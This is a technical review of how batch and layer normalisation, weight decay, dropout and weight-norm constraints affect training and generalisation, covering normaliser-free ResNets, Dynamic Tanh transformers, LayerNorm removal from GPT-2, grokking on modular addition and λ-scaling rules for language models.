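Brock, De and Smith (2021), in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, set out to reproduce without batch normalisation two effects that it has on a deep residual network at the start of training. It keeps each block's contribution small relative to h, the running vector to which the blocks add their outputs. It also removes a shift in the mean. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the next layer's summed inputs have a non-zero mean that is similar for every image. Without normalisation, this shift grows with depth until the activations for different images are nearly the same.

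To keep the contributions small, they rewrote each block as

h ← h + 0.2 · F(h/s)

where s is the standard deviation that h should have at that depth. They calculated s in advance instead of measuring it. Each block adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the variance of h, so after ten blocks the variance has risen from 1 to 1.4, and s is 1.18.

To remove the shift, they standardised the weights. If a unit has N incoming weights w with mean m and standard deviation σ, the layer uses

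ŵ = g · (w − m) / (σ√N)

where g is a constant, about 1.71 for ReLUs. Weights of 3 and 5 become −1.21 and 1.21, and so do weights of 6 and 10. The weights that the layer uses always have norm g, apart from a learned gain for each unit. This is an explicit constraint on the weights, and it keeps the convolutional layers scale-invariant. Weight decay can therefore still act through the effective learning rate in these networks, even though they have no normalisation layers.

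The constraint can reduce accuracy. When Brock and colleagues applied the recipe to EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier, its accuracy was 3.2 points lower than the batch-normalised version's. They suspect the cause is the network's depth-wise convolutions, in which each filter is applied to a single input channel. Such a 3 × 3 filter has only nine weights, so fixing their mean and size greatly restricts the values they can take. Removing the constraint from these filters raised accuracy but made training less stable.

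The recipe also fell behind batch normalisation at batch sizes of 4,096 and above. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (Brock, De and colleagues, 2021) fixed this with adaptive gradient clipping. If the ratio ‖g‖/‖w‖ of a unit's gradient norm to its weight norm exceeds a threshold τ, the method shrinks the gradient until the ratio equals τ. With τ = 0.01 and a weight norm of 5, for example, a gradient of norm 0.2 shrinks to 0.05. Without momentum, one step at learning rate η can then move a unit's weights by at most ητ of their norm, which is 1.6% at the peak learning rate of 1.6. Clipping thus explicitly caps the angular step, which batch normalisation and weight decay control only indirectly.

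### The regularisation that batch normalisation had supplied

Without extra regularisation, Brock and colleagues' normaliser-free networks fitted the training images better than batch-normalised ones but did worse on new images. They then added dropout before the last layer (drop rate 0.25) and stochastic depth, which skips whole blocks at random during training. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for networks with 288 layers. FixUp and SkipInit are earlier methods that shrink the blocks' contributions at the start of training but do not standardise the weights. Both needed half the learning rate to train stably.

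| Network | No extra regularisation (%) | With dropout and stochastic depth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| Normaliser-free | 78.1 | 79.5 |
| SkipInit | 76.3 | 78.7 |
| FixUp | 76.2 | 78.4 |

Adding regularisation improved the result by 1.4 points without batch normalisation and by 0.7 points with it. This suggests that batch normalisation's regularising effect contributed about 0.7 points at this depth. The estimate is rough because two of the five unregularised normaliser-free runs collapsed, and the table uses only the other three.

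Brock and colleagues report that their normaliser-free networks overfit dramatically without explicit regularisation. Larger networks needed more dropout, so they raised the rate from 0.2 in the smallest network, with 72 million weights, to 0.5 in the largest, with 438 million. They also used strong data augmentation throughout. Changing the weight decay did not help, possibly because the standardised layers cancel the scale of the weights. With dropout and augmentation, their networks were slightly more accurate than versions of the same architecture with batch normalisation, which were 20% to 40% slower to train.

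With much more data, removing batch normalisation helped. After pre-training on 300 million labelled images and fine-tuning (further training) on ImageNet, normaliser-free ResNets beat batch-normalised ones in all twelve comparisons, typically by about 1 point. Brock and colleagues suggest that regularisation is unnecessary at that scale and may even keep a network from using its full capacity. The result fits that explanation, although the normaliser-free networks also had standardised weights and rescaled blocks.

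### A bounded function in place of layer normalisation

Layer normalisation adds no batch noise, so its substitutes must reproduce a different effect. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) plots the outputs of trained layer normalisation layers against their inputs. Each token's values fall on a straight line, because the layer subtracts one number from all of them and divides by another. Tokens with widely spread values have flatter lines, and in deeper layers the lines together form an S-shaped curve. About 99% of values lie in the curve's nearly straight middle, and the layer squashes the few extreme ones.

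They replaced every normalisation layer with a function of this shape, Dynamic Tanh:

y = γ · tanh(αx) + β

The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, α is one learned number per layer, and γ and β are the usual scale and shift. The function treats each value separately and computes no mean or variance.

Dynamic Tanh is not scale-invariant. RMSNorm gives the same output for the input (1, 3) as for (2, 6), whereas Dynamic Tanh with α = 0.5 maps (1, 3) to (0.46, 0.91) and (2, 6) to (0.76, 0.995). Training can compensate for larger inputs by lowering α, but RMSNorm cancels the change in scale automatically.

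Replacing the normalisation layers with Dynamic Tanh hardly affected the results. On ImageNet, a base-size vision transformer reached 82.5% accuracy with Dynamic Tanh and 82.3% with layer normalisation, and a larger one reached 83.6% and 83.1%. Zhu and colleagues also trained Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights on 200 billion tokens. The final training loss was the same as with RMSNorm for the two larger models and 0.01 higher for the two smaller ones, and average scores on 15 language tasks were identical at every size. The language models needed a different starting value for α and an extra learned scale after the embeddings. In the largest of three image generators, Dynamic Tanh was slightly worse.

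*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) gives a partial explanation. It derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm by decoupling the activations, so that each value no longer depends on the others. It also describes a related function that treats outliers more like normalisation does.

In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained the base-size vision transformer with many functions f in y = γ · f(αx) + β to find out which property of the curve matters. The output of each function in the table has the same sign as its input.

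| Function f | Output for large inputs | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| erf, a slightly steeper S-curve | Levels off | 82.6 |
| tanh | Levels off | 82.5 |
| x, cut off at ±1 | Constant | 82.2 |
| ln(x² + 1) | Grows slowly | 82.1 |
| x^(2/3) | Grows faster | Training failed |
| x | Grows in proportion | Training failed |

Networks could train with an unbounded function as long as it grew slowly. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures with fast-growing functions to large gradients early in training, which arise because these functions do not limit the variance of the activations.

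The best version, which adds a learned shift inside erf, reached 82.8% accuracy. Its training loss was higher than with layer normalisation, so the gain came from better generalisation. Removing batch normalisation from the residual networks had the opposite effect, improving the fit to the training data but hurting accuracy on new images. One possible reason for the higher training loss with erf is that layer normalisation computes a separate divisor for every token, which gives the network more ways to fit its training data than a fixed curve does.

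### How much growth each placement permits

The position of the normalisation in a transformer block determines which quantities can still grow. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares placements using optimal control theory, treating the blocks as successive steps that move h towards a target. In the table, F is the attention or feed-forward part of a block and D is the number of blocks.

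| Placement | Update | Size of h after D blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | h ← LN(h + F(h)) | Fixed by the last layer's scale and shift |
| Pre-norm | h ← h + F(LN(h)) | Unlimited; with weight decay, a limit that grows exponentially with D |
| Peri-norm | h ← h + LN(F(LN(h))) | A limit that grows in proportion to D |

Kan and colleagues do not analyse post-norm, the original design, which needs a carefully tuned training schedule. The post-norm entry follows from their lemma that layer normalisation places every output on an ellipsoid determined by the layer's scale and shift parameters.

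Under pre-norm, the loss does not limit the size of the vector a block adds to h. Weight decay does, but if each block can enlarge h by 20%, 48 blocks can enlarge it by a factor of about 6,300. Under peri-norm, with scales of 1 and no shifts, 48 blocks can raise the average size of the entries of h by at most 96. A pre-norm block's sensitivity to its input also grows with its activations, and backpropagation multiplies these sensitivities across blocks. In a peri-norm block, the output normalisation cancels this growth in sensitivity.

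The placement of the normalisation layers therefore also determines how weight decay affects a block's last matrix. Under pre-norm, decay weakens the block's contribution to h. Doubling the matrix under peri-norm doesn't change that contribution, so decay on it acts only through the effective learning rate.

The theorems describe the best solutions of an idealised problem that optimises functions directly, without weights, and these may be far from what training produces. In a trained pre-norm GPT-2 XL, the growth stayed below the exponential limit. Kan and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 five times in each setting. With pre-norm, one of the five runs diverged with weight decay and three without it. No peri-norm run diverged, but all five runs without normalisation did. Five runs are too few to rank pre-norm against peri-norm with confidence, but the divergence without normalisation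 is clear.

Multiplying each block's contribution by 0.1, much as Brock and colleagues had done with 0.2, lowered the loss of the smallest pre-norm model from 5.43 to 3.13 but made almost no difference in the two larger pre-norm models.

### Taking layer normalisation out of a trained GPT-2

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, started from trained GPT-2 models. Layer normalisation divides each token's vector by its standard deviation, and they replaced this divisor with a constant, the average standard deviation at the time of replacement. The layer then applies only a fixed linear rescaling and a shift.

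Replacing all the normalisation layers at once ruined the models, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time, fine-tuning for two to six steps between replacements. They started with the layers before the feed-forward parts, then replaced those for the queries and keys, those for the values, and lastly the final layer. They also added a penalty that encouraged the vectors of different tokens to have similar standard deviations, but gradients still sometimes exploded and ended a run.

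The table compares the results with those of control models that were fine-tuned for the same number of steps but kept layer normalisation. Losses are in nats, measured on held-out web text.

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens (millions) | Loss with layer normalisation | Loss without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 157 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 259 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 310 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
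| XL | 413 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

XL has about 12 times as many weights as Small but needed only 2.6 times as many tokens. This is a rough trend at best, because it comes from four models with hand-tuned schedules, but it suggests that removal could take a manageable amount of compute for larger models. Longer fine-tuning did not close the remaining gap.

Removal also made the models easier to analyse. Researchers often estimate how much one part of a model contributes to an output score by treating the division in the final layer normalisation as constant. In GPT-2 Small, this estimate was off by about 49% on average for attention heads. Without layer normalisation, the contributions add up to the score directly, and the error is zero.

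### Confidence neurons

The models without layer normalisation were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over possible next tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. In GPT-2 XL it fell by only about 0.015.

Part of the cause is a small group of units in the last feed-forward layer, known as confidence neurons. Their outgoing weights are unusually large despite weight decay, yet they hardly change which token scores highest. Each adds to h along a direction that the output matrix maps to almost zero. This makes h longer, so the final layer normalisation divides by a larger number and all the scores shrink together.

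Suppose the part of h that affects the scores has length 3, and a confidence neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4. The length of h rises from 3 to 5, so normalisation shrinks the scores to 60% of their former size. If the scores of two tokens differed by 5, they now differ by 3, and the probability of the more likely token falls from 99.3% to 95.3%.

This mechanism cannot work when the divisor is constant. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. In the original model, this lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without layer normalisation, neither changed. These neurons do not, however, explain all of the overconfidence. In GPT-2 Small, disabling the confidence neurons in the control model made its entropy match that of the model without layer normalisation, but a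 difference in loss of about 0.06 remained.

### A constraint for training and a constraint on the function

GPT-2 diverged every time Kan and colleagues trained it from scratch without normalisation. When Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation layers from GPT-2 models that had been trained with them, the loss rose by at most 0.07 nats. Layer normalisation is therefore a constraint needed mainly for training, and the finished network can compute nearly the same predictions without it. If its divisor is held constant, layer normalisation becomes a fixed linear step, as batch normalisation already is after training.

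But for this to work, fine-tuning has to change the weights so that they keep the activations in the narrow range the layer used to enforce. In the ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the vector of the first token in a passage grows to a length of about 3,600, several times that of other tokens. After removal it stayed between about 300 and 500, even in runs without the extra penalty.

GPT-2 XL fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation performs about as well as the original only on text like that used in fine-tuning. On a broader collection of 10,000 passages, its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but its mean loss was 130 instead of 2.4. Three passages caused the whole difference in the mean. They contained tabs, page breaks and other characters in combinations missing from the fine-tuning text, and the loss on single tokens reached millions of nats. The final layer normalisation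 would have prevented this, because it fixes the length of the vector that the output matrix multiplies and so limits how large the scores can get. Layer normalisation therefore restricts the function that the network computes on unfamiliar inputs.

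## Grokking experiments: changing and fixing the weight norm

A network usually improves on its training data and on new data at about the same time, which makes it hard to tell what causes the improvement on new data. On some small tasks, the network fits every training example while still doing badly on new ones, and its test accuracy rises steeply only thousands of steps later. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. The delay lets researchers change the weights after the network has memorised its data and see whether generalisation then comes sooner or later.

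### Modular addition

The standard task is addition modulo a prime p, in which the sum wraps round to 0 when it reaches p. With p = 97, 60 + 50 gives 13, and there are 97² = 9,409 possible input pairs. Researchers train the network on some of them and test it on the rest.

A network can memorise the training pairs, which is useless for the other pairs, or it can learn a rule. For example, it could place each number n on a circle at an angle of 360n/97 degrees and add the angles. Then 60 sits at 222.7° and 50 at 185.6°. Their sum, 408.2°, is the same point on the circle as 48.2°, the angle of 13. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a trained transformer uses several circles of this kind.

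In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a small fully connected network on 20% of the pairs. The network reached 100% training accuracy at step 1,000. Test accuracy stayed at about 20% for thousands of steps and passed 99% at step 33,000.

The task is a good test of the weight norm because the lookup table and the rule both fit the training data perfectly, so training accuracy doesn't distinguish them. The networks are also small enough to train hundreds of times, and many have no normalisation, so the size of their weights affects what they compute. If a small norm causes generalisation, changing the norm should change when test accuracy rises. In these experiments, the norm usually means the norm of all the weight matrices together.

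### A favourable range of norms

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed an early explanation of grokking in *Omnigrok*. They trained networks at many fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm constant. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero above a certain norm. Test loss was lowest in a middle range and rose on both sides. They concluded that solutions which generalise lie mostly in this range.

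On this account, a network that starts with large weights quickly finds a solution that fits the training data but lies above the favourable range. The gradient is then almost zero, so only weight decay moves the weights, and the norm reaches the favourable value w_c from a starting value w₀ after about

ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ) steps

With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, halving the norm takes about 700 steps. With λ = 0.1 it takes about 7,000.

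Liu, Michaud and Tegmark tested this on a small network that learned to imitate another network from 100 examples. When they doubled the initial weights, the network failed to generalise without weight decay. With weight decay, the time it took to generalise was inversely proportional to the decay strength. When they halved the initial weights, the network generalised quickly at every decay strength.

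The delay occurs on modular addition even with ordinary initial weights. In a one-layer transformer, the weight norm rose while the network memorised and then fell below its starting value as the network generalised. When Liu, Michaud and Tegmark held the norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value throughout training, training and test accuracy rose together and the delay almost disappeared.

One of their own results shows that weight decay is not essential for grokking. A network trained without it to predict a property of molecules, with initial weights three times the usual size, still had a sharp late drop in test loss. They inferred that training itself must have some bias towards better solutions.

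### Circuits that need less weight

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explained why a small norm should favour the rule over the lookup table. They treat the network as containing two parts, called circuits, that each compute an answer. One memorises and the other generalises. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally strong output scores with a smaller norm.

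After memorisation, larger scores still lower the loss, while weight decay shrinks the weights. Suppose the generalising circuit needs a norm of 10 to give the correct answer a lead of 5 over the others, and the memorising circuit needs a norm of 15 for the same lead. With λ = 0.1, the L2 penalties are 5 and 11.25. Switching to the generalising circuit therefore lowers the total loss by 6.25 and leaves the training predictions as strong as before. Generalisation is delayed because the generalising circuit takes longer to learn.

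The account also predicts that, below some critical dataset size, memorising the training pairs takes a smaller weight norm than implementing the rule. Each extra pair is one more item to memorise, so the memorising circuit needs a larger norm as the dataset grows, whereas the rule already covers the new pair.

Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers with p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs:

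- They trained some networks on random labels, which forces them to memorise. The norm needed for a given score rose with the number of examples. In networks that had learned the rule, it did not.
- They trained a network on all the pairs until it generalised and then continued on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from 100% to near zero. This size was the same at every decay strength, as predicted, because the strength of the penalty does not change which circuit is cheaper.
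- They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above the critical size. At least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, such as 83%.

The second result is the most informative about weight decay. The network went back to memorising even though it had already learned the rule and nothing in the smaller dataset contradicted it. That is hard to explain if decay only speeds up or slows down learning, but it is consistent with the classical idea that a penalty on the norm selects among functions that fit the data equally well. The argument assumes an L2 penalty, but its predictions held even though the experiments used AdamW.

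Varma and colleagues call their account incomplete because networks can also generalise late without weight decay, though more slowly. They suggest that gradient descent itself also tends towards efficient circuits and that weight decay adds to this tendency.

### How the delay depends on weight decay

Sweeps in 2026 tested a wider range of decay strengths. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on addition modulo 97 with AdamW and η = 0.001, ten times at each decay strength. In the table, steps are counted from the start of training, and each norm is the square root of the average squared norm.

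| λ | Runs that generalised | Average step of generalisation | Norm when memorised | Norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 122 | 123 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 121 | 109 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 116 | 44 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 101 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 79 | 24 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 51 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 15 |

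Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, stronger decay brought generalisation forward by a factor of six. Truong and colleagues describe the delay after memorisation with a formula much like the one in *Omnigrok*:

delay ≈ ln(V_before / V_after) / γ

where V is the squared norm and γ is the fraction of it that disappears per step. They measured γ ≈ 1.41ηλ. At λ = 0.1 this predicts a delay of about 13,800 steps, roughly what they observed. In 60 runs at λ = 1, the prediction was off by 35% on average and was too long in 57 of them.

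They attribute the excess of γ over ηλ to Adam. But decay alone would shrink the squared norm by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step, which is faster than the measured rate. Gradient updates probably restore some of the norm, as they do in normalised layers.

Weak and strong decay fail for different reasons. At λ = 0.01 the formula gives a delay of over 100,000 steps, but the runs lasted only 15,000, so the network might still have generalised with more training. Manir and Rupa provide better evidence, since their transformers did not generalise at λ = 0.01 even after 400,000 steps. Strong decay can stop the network from memorising the training data. Manir and Rupa's fully connected network, trained with SGD, generalised fastest at λ = 0.001, but at λ = 0.002 it could not reach 99% training accuracy.

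The upper limit depends on the set-up. In Manir and Rupa's transformers, the strongest decay tested, λ = 5, gave the shortest average delay, 24,000 steps, though from only three runs.

These sweeps change the norm only indirectly, through decay. Manir and Rupa also recorded the norm at the moment of generalisation in five networks of equal width. The typical weight was then about 0.022, ranging from 0.016 to 0.025. Two networks with the same decay but different non-linear functions generalised at typical weights of 0.024 and 0.022, after delays of 54,000 and 180,000 steps. That looks like a threshold that networks reach at different speeds. However, each figure comes from a single run, and decay could produce a characteristic norm unrelated to generalisation.

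### Holding the norm fixed

To separate these possibilities, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, controlled the norm directly. They trained a fully connected network without normalisation on 40% of the pairs for p = 59, using AdamW with λ = 1. Without this control, the network generalised when its norm had fallen to about 54.6.

They then repeated the runs with the same starting weights and data. From a fixed step after memorisation, they multiplied all the weight matrices by a common factor after every update, which held the total norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6. Each layer's share of the norm could still change. The table gives the median step at which the network generalised, over 16 runs.

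| Multiple of the usual norm | Norm | Steps at η = 0.001 | Steps at η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network generalised at every one of these norms, so it does not have to reach any particular one. (A few runs at the highest norm had not finished after 30,000 steps, but all did in a longer repeat.) What changed was the time. For multiples ρ from 0.85 to 1.25, it followed

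steps to generalise ∝ e^(αρ), with α ≈ 7.6

so each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the time. At ρ = 1.30 the delay was about 30% shorter than the formula predicts. The same exponent, about 7.5, fitted networks trained with p = 41, 53, 59 and 71. The smallest problem, p = 31, was an exception, because at 0.85 times its usual norm the network memorised but did not generalise in the time allowed. Its weights may have been too small to express the rule well.

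The clamp also cancels weight decay almost completely, because it rescales the matrices to the chosen norm after every step. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the only remaining effect of decay is to make each update 0.1% larger relative to the weights. These networks therefore generalised with a constant norm and practically no decay. The circuit account may explain this. When the total norm is fixed, one circuit's norm can grow only if the other's shrinks, and the network can lower its loss by shifting norm to the efficient circuit. At a large norm the training loss is already tiny, so the shift lowers it less. Truong and colleagues did not manipulate the circuits, so this remains a conjecture.

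The results in the table also test whether the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖ for Adam, sets the delay. This rate is about six times as large with η = 0.008 and a norm of 71.0 as with η = 0.001 and a norm of 54.6, yet the network took four times as long to generalise with the first settings. In this network, the norm therefore affected the delay separately from its effect on the effective learning rate.

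Only a lasting change to the weight norm had a large effect on the time to grok. Rescaling the weights once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times their usual norm, changed this time by at most about 15%, because training soon restored the norm. Starting from smaller weights without holding their norm fixed also made little difference.

Truong and colleagues concede that clamping the weights below their usual norm speeds up generalisation no more than stronger decay does. They argue that the long delays from clamping above that norm are a separate effect, because no decay setting produces such high norms. But they compared only λ from 1 to 8. Elsewhere in the same paper, networks with λ = 0.3 generalised at a norm of about 63, the same norm as the 1.15 clamp. Weaker decay therefore reaches part of that range, which weakens their case for a separate effect.

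### Layer normalisation alters the effect

If the norm controls the delay before generalisation by setting the scale of the network's outputs, normalisation should weaken that control. Truong and colleagues tested this on a one-layer attention model. With layer normalisation, the total norm at the moment of generalisation varied by 15% to 17% as they changed the amount of training data. The norm of the output matrix, which follows the last normalisation layer and so still sets the scale of the outputs, varied by only 3% to 5%. Holding any single group of weights at a higher norm delayed generalisation by at most a factor of about two.

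Removing layer normalisation brought back the exponential delay. The median times were 718 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm, 6,608 at 1.00 and 73,966 at 1.15. The exponent was about 15, twice that of the fully connected network. The comparison is consistent with the proofs about scale invariance.

### Generalisation without a shrinking norm

Several studies nevertheless argue that the norm is not the cause. Truong and colleagues summarise the main ones:

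- Golechha (2024) observed late generalisation on handwritten digits and film reviews outside the expected range of norms, even without weight decay and while the norm was growing. Singh and colleagues (2025) also produced it with a growing norm and no decay.
- Minegishi and colleagues found that a sparse network, with most connections removed, generalised faster than a dense one of the same norm.
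- Notsawo and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual penalty with ones that favour sparse or low-rank weights. The networks still generalised late, often while their norm grew. Extra depth could also produce the effect without any explicit penalty.
- Lyle and colleagues (2025) attributed the transition to the effective learning rate and sped up the learning of features by raising it.

Training without regularisation can also produce sudden instabilities called slingshots. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a spike that occurs while the norm of the final layers grows, after which the norm levels off. Thilak and colleagues proposed that slingshots cause the late generalisation. Slingshots cannot be the whole cause, because most of the networks Varma and colleagues trained generalised late without them.

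*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) reports another apparent counterexample. In a four-layer transformer with layer normalisation, Verma either gave new random weights to two of the eight attention heads (parallel units that decide which inputs to combine) or cut the weight norm once to a typical value. At λ = 0.05, the new random weights reduced later differences in the heads' behaviour, while cutting the norm had no significant effect.

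This is weak evidence on whether the norm controls grokking. Verma measured the behaviour of the heads, and every network that completed training generalised, whatever the treatment. Verma also changed the norm only once, in a network with layer normalisation, and the clamp experiments suggest that both features make a strong effect unlikely.

The clamp result reconciles some of the findings. It explains why freely trained networks seem to have a threshold, since weight decay brings similar networks to similar norms, and why other networks generalise above or below it. In networks without normalisation, it is also evidence that the effective learning rate is not the full explanation. With layer normalisation, the norm of most matrices can act only through the effective learning rate, so the explanation of Lyle and colleagues remains plausible for those networks.

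Clamping the weight norm shows that a larger norm slows generalisation when nothing else changes, but this does not explain the sparsity and low-rank experiments, where another penalty also changes the structure of the weights. Weight decay favours low-rank products of weight matrices, so a small norm may be only one of several ways to reach a simple solution. Together, the results suggest that the norm affects how fast an unnormalised network moves from memorising to generalising, but that the network can generalise without reaching a small norm.

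This also makes the clamp experiment mainly evidence about the path of training. Except in the p = 31 case, both the lookup table and the rule were possible under every norm limit tested. The results of Varma and colleagues more strongly support the idea that decay selects the final function, because their networks returned to memorising when the data no longer allowed the rule to use a smaller weight norm than memorising.

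### How far small arithmetic tasks speak for other networks

Varma and colleagues point out that their account of grokking needs two kinds of circuit with nothing in between, a condition that modular addition meets but most tasks don't. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, facts and much else, using circuits that differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned, so its performance is unlikely to improve in one sudden jump.

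To produce delayed generalisation on handwritten digits, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had to cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarge the initial weights. On film reviews, weights six times the usual size produced only a weak delay. They reported no clear sign of grokking in large language models. Pretraining in a single pass over the data leaves almost no generalisation gap, so there is little memorisation for weight decay to undo.

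Even among networks that learn modular arithmetic, values measured on one network do not apply well to another. Verma estimated that a transformer needed a weight decay of about 0.016 to generalise within the training time, while a fully connected network needed about 0.051. The delay can also disappear on a different task. In the sweep study, networks that learned whether the sum of three chosen bits was odd or even generalised as soon as they fitted the training data, and their norm then grew. The clamp study found a delay on a similar task, but there a high norm had the same effect as weak decay.

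Small experiments can also mislead because individual runs are fragile. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 weights on addition modulo 10 and counted a run as successful if its test accuracy reached 70%. The success rate was 20% without weight decay, 27% at λ = 0.01, 90% at λ = 0.1 and 0% at λ = 1.

Ootani then trained the same 300 starting points on one processor thread and on four. This changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so the rounding. The outcome flipped in 49 cases, but the total number of successes hardly changed (74 and 81). Changing from a CPU to a GPU flipped 19 of 100 outcomes. The effects in the clamp experiments, which used 12 to 16 runs per setting, were far larger than this kind of noise. The single-run norms reported by Manir and Rupa are much less reliable.

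## Training sweeps on language models: how much weight decay and dropout help

Grokking experiments train small networks on the same few thousand examples over and over, while large language models train on most of their text once or a few times. Much of what researchers know about weight decay and dropout in large language models comes from sweeps over λ and the dropout rate.

### One pass over the data or many

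Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, trained autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion language models, which learn to fill in tokens hidden at random. Each model had 1 billion weights and trained on 96 billion tokens, which were either all new or the same 1 billion tokens read 96 times. Ni and colleagues ran each version with and without weight decay.

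On new data, neither the autoregressive nor the diffusion model benefited from weight decay, and training converged faster without it. On repeated data, removing weight decay severely worsened the autoregressive model's validation loss and benchmark scores. It barely affected the diffusion model, although that model also ended better with decay. One likely reason is that random masking gives the diffusion model a slightly different prediction task each time a passage repeats.

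*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies training on a fixed amount of text with no limit on computation. It reports that larger models and more passes over the text eventually lead to overfitting, and that the best weight decay coefficient is 30 times the standard one, or about 3 if the standard is λ = 0.1. With regularisation tuned in this way, the loss kept falling as the models grew.

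Both results fit the classical view that weight decay matters when a network can memorise its data, but they do not show that decay works by restricting what the network can represent. Image classifiers also see their data many times, yet in the batch-normalised classifier of Zhang and colleagues, most of the benefit of decay came from layers where a smaller weight norm does not rule out any functions.

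The one effect weight decay had in all four comparisons by Ni and colleagues was to keep the weight norm from growing. They warn that large weights can push a model's output scores into a range where 16-bit arithmetic is coarse. Above 128, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are at least 1 apart, so scores of 130.0 and 130.4 both round to 130.

### Why single-pass results disagree

D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay lowered the training loss of a GPT-2 model that had almost no generalisation gap. Han and colleagues found that it lowered validation loss in several single-pass models, but Ni and colleagues found no benefit. Three differences probably explain much of the disagreement.

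- **The end of the schedule.** In the runs of Liu, Zheng and colleagues, decay lowered the loss only if the final decline of the learning rate was long enough. Faster early convergence without decay, as Ni and colleagues saw, fits this account, because the benefit of decay appears late.
- **The size of λ.** In the smaller Llama models of Han and colleagues, values below 0.1 hardly changed the loss, and the best results came at 0.5. A comparison of one setting with no decay can miss the useful range.
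- **The length of training relative to the model.** Ni and colleagues trained on 96 tokens per parameter (per trainable number in the model). The lowest loss for a given amount of computation usually comes at about 20, and the best λ falls as the ratio rises.

The gain in long runs is also small. In *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), tuning λ lowered the validation loss from 2.810 to 2.805 in a model with 111 million parameters trained on 200 tokens per parameter. That difference is easy to miss on a plotted curve. None of these studies varied the three factors separately, so this explanation is still an inference.

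### A scaling rule for λ

Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of language models to find out how the best λ depends on the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the batch size B, measured in tokens. They started from the fading time of old updates, 1/(ηλ) steps. A run takes D/B steps, so the fading time as a fraction of the whole run is

τ = B / (ηλD)

For example, if a run takes 100,000 steps and ηλ = 0.00005, the fading time is 20,000 steps and τ is 0.2. The final weights then consist mostly of updates from the last part of training. (This view treats each update as independent of the earlier weights, which is false, as Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge, but it predicts their results well.)

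For a model with 610 million weights and a fixed amount of data, the best τ stayed roughly constant as the batch grew from 63 to 2,016 text sequences, so the best weight decay λ rose in proportion to the batch size. Doubling the batch halves the number of steps, so each step has to shrink the weights twice as much for old updates to fade at the same rate per token. Raising the learning rate η would also shrink the weights more per step, but above a certain learning rate the loss jumped and never recovered.

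This is evidence that weight decay helps by changing the path of training rather than by limiting capacity. A limit on capacity should depend on the model and the data, which were the same in all these runs, yet the best λ rose about 32-fold. By the balance formula for Adam-like updates, that rise would reduce the equilibrium norm by a factor of between 5 and 6. If a particular final norm were what mattered, the best norm should not change with the batch size. However, the change in norm is calculated rather than measured, and the formula ignores that larger batches make successive updates more alike.

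The best τ fell as training got longer, roughly as (D/N)^(−0.5), from a value near 1 at one token per parameter. Substituting this into the definition of τ gives a rule of thumb:

λ ≈ B / (η · √(D · N))

With the same model, batch and learning rate, seven times as much data lowers the best λ by a factor of about 2.6. Bergsma and colleagues checked the fitted law on four runs left out of the fit. One, with 3.3 billion weights, needed 1,000 times the computation of their smallest run.

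Tuning λ gave a lower loss than tuning η at six of eight batch sizes, but the gains over the default settings were modest. At a batch size of 252 sequences, tuning λ did not improve on the default of 0.1, which gave a loss of 2.563. At 8,064 sequences, tuning λ cut the loss from 2.923 to 2.891, while tuning η did not help.

### Varying the step size and the norm separately

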